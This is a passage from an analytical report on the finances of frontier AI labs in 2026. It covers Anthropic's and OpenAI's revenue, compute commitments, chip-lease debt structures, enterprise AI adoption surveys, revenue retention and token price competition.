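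The supply of chips is also a limit. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, because a chip that answers requests can usually also run experiments or help train a model. In the first half, Anthropic took in an average of almost $7 for every $1 of compute it spent on customers. When customers are waiting, moving chips from research to inference earns money that can buy more compute later, but it delays experiments now.

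By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in those six months, so serving customers took at most 27% of the total. Most of the rest presumably went to research and training. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds the total compute bill, so it probably includes other costs such as researchers' pay.

### Anthropic's first nine months of 2026

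The table below combines figures from Sacra and from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The split between the first two quarters is partly calculated from Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute costs.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
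| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. After other costs, it had an operating loss of $567 million.

The other costs include two large items that used no cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) lists $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion of charitable contributions, most of which came from a programme that matches employees' donations. Without these two items, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $2.5 billion. Pay in shares is a cost to existing shareholders, who then own less of the company, but it doesn't reduce the money available for compute.

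If serving customers still cost 15% of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic could have paid for its research compute without investors' money, making F zero in the formula. Serving customers would have cost about $2.5 billion. Other cash costs, including researchers' salaries, were about $4.6 billion. That would have left $9.8 billion for research compute, on which Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion.

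Nolan reports that Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute from its multi-year deals. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter, about half the total. If the same capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

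Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion. One reason for the difference is that operating cash flow excludes costs such as pay in shares. Operating cash flow also depends on when customers pay and when Anthropic pays its suppliers, and it excludes most purchases of buildings and equipment, so not all of it is available for research.

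Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter is a very poor guide to whether it can pay for compute. About $21.9 billion of the loss came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion through a note that will become 10 million shares, each worth $100. If the share price rises to $150, the note is worth $1.5 billion, and the company has to record the extra $500 million as a loss. No money leaves the company, and the debt disappears when the note becomes shares. Anthropic's loss was so large because investors valued the company much more highly than before.

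Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Since its founding, it had therefore spent only about $10 billion more than its customers had paid it. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, partly to expand compute, but most of its investors' money was still unspent at the end of September.

### The bills Anthropic has agreed to pay

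Anthropic's current accounts leave out most of what it will owe. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity. EconoTimes reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or $67.8 billion.

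Anthropic can pay that year's bill without any growth. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and almost $15 billion that it could borrow through an existing credit line. On November 18, it priced its initial public offering, selling 956 million new shares at $83 each and raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

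The later years are harder to cover. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall between October 2026 and the end of 2030, but only $69.8 billion of that falls in the first twelve months. The rest averages about $116 billion a year, nearly three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter.

To estimate roughly how much revenue Anthropic needs, suppose it buys no compute beyond these contracts, its other cash costs stay at $18.5 billion a year, and it starts with $211 billion in cash and investments, including the proceeds of the share sale.

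| Annual revenue from October 2026 | First-year shortfall | Shortfall in each later year | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter rate) | $54 billion | $101 billion | spring 2029 |
| $68 billion (the third-quarter rate) | $20 billion | $67 billion | summer 2030 |
| $135 billion (twice the third-quarter rate) | none | about zero | not before 2031 |

Anthropic could lose half its revenue and still meet its contracts for about two and a half years. If its revenue doubled and stayed there, it could meet them through 2030 without raising more money. This is a much safer position than the one in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

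The real costs could be lower, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments are ones that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If all of that fell due before 2031, the firm commitments would come to only about $55 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the example of the SpaceX contract, which runs until May 2029 but which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also means SpaceX could take the capacity back. Costs could also be higher, because Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion over time under contracts with no fixed price, which the $895.4 billion leaves out. Its staff and marketing costs are also unlikely to stay flat.

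Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Sacra reports that, at the end of September, signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, about 20% of its compute bill due within a year. According to Kahn, Anthropic has been trying to narrow this gap by offering companies cheaper tokens if they agree to minimum spending over several years. Most of the revenue in the table would still have to come from customers who are free to leave.

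These contracts also don't buy enough compute to keep scaling at the recent pace. Compute spending of $116 billion a year would be about three times the third-quarter rate, whereas OpenAI's compute tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. Each dollar will buy more compute as chips improve, but Anthropic would probably still have to sign more contracts to keep up that pace. It would need more revenue or more investors to pay for them.

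### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI depends far more on its investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That was about 2.6 times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. But its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

These figures imply that OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion in a single quarter, from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the next, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The loss shrank relative to revenue, from about $1.50 for each dollar OpenAI earned to $1.09, so the business would eventually break even if revenue kept growing faster than costs in percentage terms. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement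 that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability."

Anthropic's and OpenAI's adjusted figures are fairly comparable because both exclude stock-based pay. On that basis, Anthropic made $2.5 billion in the quarter and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock-based pay at another $2.6 billion and cautions that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. The two labs count cloud sales differently, but that doesn't explain the gap because it affects revenue, not profit.

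OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. At that rate, it would take in about $12.5 billion a quarter. If costs stayed at the third-quarter level, its quarterly loss would fall to $8.4 billion. To break even at those costs, OpenAI would need annualised revenue of about $84 billion.

In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the run rate was about $50 billion, barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to show that demand has levelled off, especially after such a strong quarter. But if the run rate stayed flat for a long time while losses kept growing, that would count against the second premise.

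OpenAI's revenue is probably more stable than its changing run rate suggests. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the $50 billion run rate was $20 billion lower than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure had included all the money from sales through partners, as Anthropic's does. If so, the drop came from a change in how OpenAI counted sales rather than a loss of business.

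Investors are still willing to fund OpenAI's losses. The company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has raised the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That $11 billion would cover about one quarter's adjusted loss. OpenAI has postponed its public share sale until 2027.

The gap is even wider when counting only revenue from the narrow customer groups. Businesses supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, or $5 billion a quarter, against costs of $20.9 billion. Consumers supply the other half. Some of OpenAI's more than 100 million paying users are the heavy users in the narrow-revenue argument, but most are probably ordinary subscribers. In August, advertising, which depends on a mass audience, was on track to bring in only $1 billion a year.

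### Borrowing against future revenue

A lab can order a data centre without having the full price, because it can promise to rent the capacity for years and another company can borrow against that promise. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, describes how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had found nearly $50 billion of debt connected to those plans.

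Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The deal works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to rent the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this deal, borrows money from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It receives the money in about 16 stages, as the chips arrive.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, then uses the rent to repay the investors with interest.
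4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers most of what the protected investors have still lost, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom accepts this risk because it earns more when labs use more TPUs. Its promise also makes the loan cheaper, as the three groups of lenders show.

| Lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's protection |
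|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the A2 lenders had also demanded 8.5%, interest in the first full year would have been up to $660 million higher. They accepted a lower rate partly because they are repaid before the B lenders, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the saving.

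The size of the rent shows how far ahead of its revenue Anthropic was buying. Suppose its payments repay the whole $34.5 billion in five equal yearly amounts, at an average interest rate of 6%. Each payment would be

$34.5 billion × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) = $8.2 billion

That payment would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when the company announced the plan, but would take 12% at its third-quarter rate. The lenders who committed money before the jump in revenue have so far been right about Anthropic's growth.

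The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest at one site, Lake Mariner. Epoch AI suggests the rate is so high partly because construction could run late and Google's support has limits.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. The evidence supports this for Anthropic, but Anthropic is an unusually favourable case because its revenue rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. The deals also show more confidence in Broadcom and Google than in Anthropic, because only the $4.5 billion of B notes, 9% of the debt, had no support from Broadcom or Google.

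Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the prices in Epoch AI's study, chips and data centres for 20 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion. Lenders who were willing to supply $50 billion may not supply 18 times as much, and Broadcom and Google can guarantee only so much debt before they put their own credit at risk.

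### Are investors paying for diffusion in advance?

A critic of the narrow-revenue argument could reply that lenders and investors pay for compute now only because they expect AI to spread through the whole economy later. If so, funding for AI progress would still depend on the prospect of broad adoption.

This objection is weak for lenders. Holders of the B notes earn 8.5% whether AI reaches every hospital or remains mostly a tool for programmers. They need Anthropic to pay its rent for five years, and they gain nothing more if AI transforms the economy after that. The other lenders are relying partly on Broadcom and Google, whose income comes largely from established businesses such as chips and online advertising. Those businesses have huge markets, but they don't depend on hospitals and law firms reorganising their work around AI.

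Shareholders are betting on much more growth. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate, to justify its valuation of $965 billion. Programming alone probably can't bring in that much. The share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so its new shareholders presumably expect even more. Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above the expected range. But *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes an investment chief who thought the valuation was too high, partly because the size of the market was unknown.

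Revenue growth could come from diffusion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says that better models and wider adoption have both driven the labs' revenue, and that revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving. One explanation it considers for the jump in revenue in 2026 is that coding agents became good enough for much more work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Adoption then rose within months. If that explanation is right, the extra revenue came from a faster kind of diffusion than the one the dependence claim is about.

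How much the objection matters therefore depends on how much of its investors' money a lab has to spend. Anthropic had spent very little of its investors' money by September, so their hopes for 2030 explain its large reserves much better than they explain the compute it had already used. Those reserves make it easier to sign contracts for later years, so expected diffusion already affects how much compute Anthropic can order. OpenAI, by contrast, covers about half its costs with money from sources other than customers. It needs investors to keep believing in future growth, whether from programmers or from everyone else.

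Investors can also be wrong about how far AI will spread. If shareholders pay for a training run because they expect hospitals to adopt AI by 2030, and hospitals don't, the shareholders lose money but the lab still has the model. However, investors can stop funding AI labs much faster than hospitals can change how they work. If investors stopped now, Anthropic could keep paying for several years for the compute it has ordered, while OpenAI would have to run down its cash or cut its spending by about half.

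## Trial budgets and lasting enterprise spending

Both labs need their customers to keep paying, and the third premise of the narrow-revenue argument is that they will. That premise could be wrong if many companies are only trying AI out and stop paying when they review their costs.

### Pilots and production

A pilot is a limited trial that a company runs to test whether a tool is worth buying. A production deployment is a system that the company relies on for everyday work. Companies often pay for pilots out of an innovation budget, which is money for experiments that may fail. A department usually has to pay for a production system out of its regular budget, where it must weigh the expense against salaries and rent.

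Suppose an insurer spends $200,000 from its innovation budget on an AI agent that processes a few hundred old claims. If the finance director cancels the trial, no customer notices. A year later, the agent handles 5,000 new claims a month and costs the claims department $1 million a year. It does work that used to take 30 people, each paid $60,000 a year. Cancelling it would save $1 million but add $1.8 million in wages, so the claims manager has a good reason to keep paying for it.

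Spending has probably moved into production if a named manager pays for it out of a regular budget and work stops when the system goes down. A long contract is a weaker sign, because companies sometimes sign three-year deals for software that nobody uses. Spending can also last under short contracts, as it does with electricity, which companies rarely stop buying.

Coding tools are harder to classify. Many companies use them every day and pay for them from the engineering budget, but an online shop stays open if its developers lose Claude Code. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that companies may build more software when it gets cheaper, whereas faster claims processing may leave less work to do. That makes coding the better market for growth. In a recession, though, a company can postpone new software more easily than an insurer can postpone processing claims.

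### What the surveys measured

The best-known evidence that companies get little from AI is a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. According to Fortune (2025), 95% of organisations reported no effect on profit and loss from their formal AI investments. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. The sample is small, and conference attendees are not typical managers.

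Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report's statement that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were producing millions of dollars in value and most of the others had no measurable effect on profit and loss. This is narrower than saying that 95% of AI projects failed, which is how people often misread it. A small pilot could save money without visibly affecting a large company's accounts.

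The MIT report also found that 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI systems, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. So about one in four organisations that ran a pilot reached production.

The MIT researchers also found that only 40% of companies had official subscriptions, but employees at more than 90% used personal chatbot accounts for work, Fortune reports. A company that is cutting costs can't cancel a subscription that an employee pays for. All of this research predates the boom in coding agents.

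Bain surveyed 951 companies for a study published in 2026. Among those that had measured their savings from AI, results were well below targets:

| Cost saving | Companies that aimed for it | Companies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% | 40% |
| 11% to 20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21% to 30% | 17% | 10% |

Still, The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43% of companies saved more than 10%. These percentages don't show whether the companies saved more than they spent on AI.

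Nine in ten of the companies were increasing their AI budgets anyway. That is good for the labs' revenue next year, but companies that keep missing their targets may eventually cut their spending.

Other surveys suggest that AI's benefits for particular tasks are clearer than its effect on profits. BCG, another consulting firm, asked 152 chief executives, and nearly nine in ten said their companies were seeing benefits in targeted areas. Only 14% clearly defined the effect on profit for all their AI projects. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but METR's first trial showed that people can believe this even when AI is slowing them down. All three firms sell advice on using AI, so the firms benefit if companies think they are missing out on large gains.

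### How much spending is still experimental?

The clearest public estimate of the split between trial and lasting budgets comes from 2024, when Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers and found that 60% of companies' spending on generative AI came from innovation budgets. In its 2025 survey, 47% of AI deals reached production, compared with 25% for ordinary software. Menlo has a reason to emphasise good news because it has invested in Anthropic, but the 60% figure is not good news for AI companies.

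The experimental share has probably fallen since then. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and few companies would increase an innovation budget that fast. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic's enterprise business shows customers moving from isolated experiments to production. But AI still takes up little of most technology budgets. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026, in which 63% of organisations gave AI 10% or less of their technology budget and 78% planned to spend more.

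Ramp's billing data shows what companies actually paid, but it can't directly separate pilots from production. Spending on older models is a hint of production use, because a company that has built a model into a working system usually has to test a newer one before switching. In July 2026, at least 18% of the Anthropic spending that Ramp tracked went to version 4.6 or older models, according to figures posted by Willison. Some of those customers may have preferred a cheaper model.

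Anthropic's own figures are similar, with more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue coming from models released in the six months to September 30. Jordan Nanos attributed the rest to large companies that take time to upgrade, in a discussion of the prospectus at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. But not all of the 80% is experimental spending, since developers can usually switch models in a coding tool easily.

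These rapid upgrades also make it harder for Anthropic to save money by cutting research. Lorica argues that such cuts might improve its margins for a while but could give competitors an opening. If customers expect a better model every few months, Anthropic has to keep funding research to keep part of its current revenue.

### Why 900% retention doesn't mean commitment

Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that existing customers now spend about $9 for every $1 they spent a year ago. The measure compares the same customers' spending in the latest quarter and the same quarter a year earlier, so it excludes new customers.

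If this rate applied to all $1.4 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, those customers would have spent $12.6 billion a year later, or about 74% of its revenue. The true figure may be lower, because the measure covers only customers who meet Anthropic's criteria. Still, most of the growth seems to have come from companies that had already tried Claude and chose to buy more.

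A company can also have 900% net revenue retention after losing most of its customers. Suppose ten customers each spend $100,000 in a quarter. A year later, seven have left and the other three spend $3 million each. Total quarterly spending has risen from $1 million to $9 million, so retention is 900%. Lorica attributes the high figure to customers who started small, and it is much easier to turn a $100,000 pilot into a $900,000 contract than a $100 million contract into a $900 million one.

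Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this total includes payments for services Anthropic has yet to deliver and other amounts due under contracts that customers can't cancel. It equals less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total grew 28% during the quarter, while quarterly revenue grew 47%, so usage was growing faster than commitments.

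Because customers pay by use, their spending can grow fast with little commitment. A company might commit to spending $1 million a year for three years, then find the tool so useful that it spends $9 million in the second year. Anthropic's retention figure for that customer would be excellent, but the customer could cut its spending by 89% the following year without breaking the contract.

Analysts had underestimated Anthropic's growth, and some had also overestimated how committed its customers were. PitchBook's June note used a retention figure of 140% and contrasted Anthropic with consumer AI businesses, whose customers stay out of habit rather than because of a contract. The filing suggests that most of Anthropic's business customers have no contract that commits them to stay either. By the Morningstar interview, Rolfes was describing the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

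### The backlash over AI bills

Many companies began to question their AI bills in the first half of 2026. In June, Altman told CNBC that corporate concern about costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far," according to Axios. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Rolfes cited Uber, which had supposedly received an enormous bill and decided it was far too high.

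Billing by use makes such surprises likely, because thousands of developers can each increase the bill without approval. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had already cut back because of the cost. It advises companies to resist long-term contracts, consider using several labs' models and link their AI use to measurable results. Some executives also talked about moving to cheaper models.

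Heavy users' spending is easy to cut, even at a company that intends to keep its AI tool. A spending cap can lower the bill substantially without taking AI away from most staff. Suppose 1,000 developers cost an average of $200 a month each, for a total of $200,000, and the heaviest 5% cost $1,500 each. Capping everyone at $500 would save $50,000 on those 50 heavy users alone, cutting the bill by at least a quarter.

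Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about 70% between late May and the end of October, despite the backlash. Some companies must have cut back, but others more than made up for it. This is the best evidence so far that the revenue can hold up when customers review their costs, though it comes from a period when most companies were still increasing their AI budgets.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this was the first quarter in the filing to add less than the one before it. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Price cuts also contributed. If Mowshowitz is right, customers were choosing other labs rather than giving up on AI, which is bad for Anthropic but does little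 to weaken the argument that a few high-paying customer groups can fund frontier AI development.

### Customers that live on investors' money

Some of the labs' customers are startups that spend more than they earn. Suppose one has $12 million in the bank. Each month it takes in $300,000 from its own customers, pays a lab $400,000 for tokens and spends $500,000 on staff. It loses $600,000 a month, so its money runs out in 20 months. To break even without cutting costs, it would need to triple its revenue.

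If the startup fails, the lab doesn't necessarily lose the full $400,000 a month, because the startup's customers might buy a similar product from another company that uses the lab's models. But investors had been covering most of the cost, so those customers would probably have to pay more and might use the product less.

Cursor may have been a large example in 2025, but its revenue has since grown so much that its customers can now pay for much more of what it spends on models. A graphic in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows 80% to 90% of new AI ventures fading within three to five years. This is speculation, and the ventures that disappear may not be the ones that spend the most.

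Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of its revenue that comes from venture-funded companies. That share could be significant, since the biggest American companies supplied at most a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If venture-funded customers supplied 20% of Anthropic's revenue and half of that spending disappeared, Anthropic would lose 10%. Anthropic has also invested in other companies, but EconoTimes reports that the filing describes the value of those investments as not material, so Anthropic is unlikely to be funding much of its own demand.

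The timing would make such a loss worse, because when investors become cautious, startups have less to spend on AI just as the labs find it harder to raise money. R and F in the budget constraint from the start of this report would fall together. OpenAI is much more exposed than Anthropic because it needs new money every quarter.

### How much would survive a downturn?

Contracts guarantee little of Anthropic's revenue, so most of the revenue that survives a downturn will have to come from customers who are free to leave. But Anthropic could lose half its revenue and still pay for its compute until 2029. A loss that large would require very sharp cuts by customers. If coding supplies half of revenue, for example, spending on coding would have to fall by 30% and spending on everything else by 70%. An ordinary recession would probably do less damage. Coding tools cost little compared with developers'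 wages, and companies that lay off staff may want the remaining employees to use more AI. Large companies would also save very little by cancelling a service that makes up less than 0.1% of their expenses.

More than half of Anthropic's revenue would therefore probably survive, but this judgement is based on a very short record. Cape Fear Advisors had only six quarters of growth to study, and even its slowdown scenario has revenue rising to about $82 billion next year. A smaller drop in revenue could seriously hurt OpenAI. If its revenue fell by 20% from the third-quarter level and its costs stayed the same, its adjusted quarterly loss would grow from $10.9 billion to $12.9 billion.

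The most useful missing figure is gross revenue retention, which counts cancellations and cuts but ignores increases. In the example of the ten customers, it would be 30% instead of 900%. Anthropic could also report how much revenue comes from systems in production and from customers that lose money. As a listed company, it will have to publish regular accounts, which will show whether contracted revenue starts to grow faster than usage. That would mean customers are committing themselves to AI as well as using more of it.

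## Price competition and cheaper models

The third premise also depends on prices. If competition forces the labs to charge much less, their revenue could shrink even if every customer stays.

### When models become interchangeable

Commoditisation occurs when buyers stop caring who makes a product and choose the cheapest. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model. The model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and the lab charges $5, leaving $4 towards the $1 billion. If a rival then offers an equally good model for $4, the lab has to match that price, and the rival has a reason to try $3. Each can gain by undercutting the other until the price reaches $1. That price covers only chips and electricity, leaving nothing to recover the $1 billion or develop the next model.

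Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), companies selling access to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models in 2024 appeared to charge less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. They could sustain such low prices because Meta had paid for the training.

Anthropic is far from this point. It took in almost $7 for every $1 it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026.

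Prices don't always fall that far, even for identical products. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 to 90 between November 2024 and December 2025, mostly because of open-weight models. Yet these companies often charged very different prices for the same model, and faster services tended to cost more.

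### Large customers have more to gain from switching

Suppose a company pays a lab $100 million a year, and 60% of that goes to tasks that a model costing a tenth as much can do well enough. If the company moves those tasks to the cheaper model, its bill falls to $46 million. The lab keeps the customer but loses 60% of the revenue. A small firm that pays $10,000 a year could save $5,400 the same way, which might not cover an engineer's time to test the cheaper model.

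Concentrated revenue is therefore more exposed to price competition. Anthropic's five largest customers paid it an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026, so a 1% saving would average about $17 million per customer.

Few companies seemed to divide up their work like this in 2025. In any given month, more than half of the firms in the Azure data used only one model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one. However, the share using several models had doubled in two years, from about 25% to 50%. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the data would miss a company's use of Claude through Amazon. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once, but many of OpenRouter's customers are startups, and switching models there is easy.

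By 2026, companies often used both OpenAI and Anthropic and moved work between the two after new releases, according to Sacra. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating."

Moves between labs at similar prices don't reduce the labs' combined revenue, but price cuts and moves to open-weight models do.

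### How much extra usage a price cut needs

Price elasticity is roughly the percentage by which usage rises divided by the percentage by which the price falls. A 10% price cut raises usage by about 5% if elasticity is 0.5, and by about 20% if it is 2. A price cut increases revenue only if elasticity is above 1.

Suppose a lab sells 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million and spends $1.50 per million to serve them. Serving then takes 15% of the price, the same share as at Anthropic. Now suppose the lab halves its price.

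| | Before the cut | Usage doubles | Usage grows 2.43 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | 243 trillion |
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,214 million |
| Cost of serving customers | $150 million | $300 million | $364 million |
| Left for research and other costs | $850 million | $700 million | $850 million |

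If usage doubles after the price halves, revenue recovers, but the lab has $150 million less to spend on research because it has to serve twice as many tokens. To restore the full $850 million for research, usage has to grow to 2.43 times its original level, which takes 2.43 times as many chips unless each chip can serve more tokens. If the cost of serving each token also halves, doubling usage is enough. A price cut therefore does much less harm when it passes on a technical saving than when a rival forces it.

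Estimates of the price elasticity of demand vary widely. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. At that rate, halving the price would cut revenue almost in half. Demirer and colleagues put elasticity just above 1, so halving the price would leave revenue about the same or slightly higher.

Both estimates are imperfect guides for a lab. *State of AI* compares different models, and because the expensive ones tend to be better, the comparison hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues compare sellers of the same model, so part of the extra usage they find comes from customers who switch sellers. If every seller cut prices at once, usage would probably rise less than this estimate suggests. An industry-wide price war would therefore probably reduce total revenue in the short run.

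Usage could respond more strongly to lower prices over several years, because developers can build products that were too expensive before. An early 2025 essay from Epoch AI argues that cheaper AI will increase total spending on it if AI can readily replace other inputs, such as human labour. The essay gives computers as a counterexample. Their prices fell sharply for decades, and spending on them rose to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but that share then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one.

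In its filing, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic estimates that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. At the old prices, third-quarter usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion, so the average price fell by about 3.4% while usage grew by 52%.

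Anthropic needed only about 4% more usage to make up for the cuts, even if each token cost as much to serve as before. But the cuts can't explain most of the 52% growth, because that would imply an implausibly high price elasticity of demand, about 15. Anthropic's customers were using much more AI for other reasons, such as better coding agents, which made the cuts easy to absorb.

The price cuts still reduced profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic mainly blames expensive short-term compute, but the margin would have been about 18% if customers had used the same amount at the old prices.

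### What tokens cost in 2026

Labs charge more for output tokens, which a model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. The July prices below come from PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), and the autumn prices from Sacra.

| Model | Lab | List price per million output tokens | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $4.25 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $6 | July 2026 |
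| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6 | July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $10 | Autumn 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $12 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $20 | Autumn 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30 | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $50 | Autumn 2026 |

Opus became 20% cheaper between versions 4.8 and 5.5. AllMind reports that Anthropic also cancelled a Sonnet 5 price increase, from $10 to $15 per million output tokens, that was due on September 1.

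List prices can be misleading. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a customer could pay 30% more at the same price per token. But Anthropic reduced the price of rereading recently processed text with Fable 5.1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which brings the cost of the loyalty-points task from the section on coding down from $2.50 to about $1.70.

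OpenAI released a more expensive model in April 2026, but Sacra also describes the company as competing for developers through "aggressive API price cuts". In mid-August, GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter by tokens, while Claude Opus 5 was ninth. Luna didn't necessarily earn more, because its output tokens cost a fifth as much as those of OpenAI's pricier GPT-5.6 Sol.

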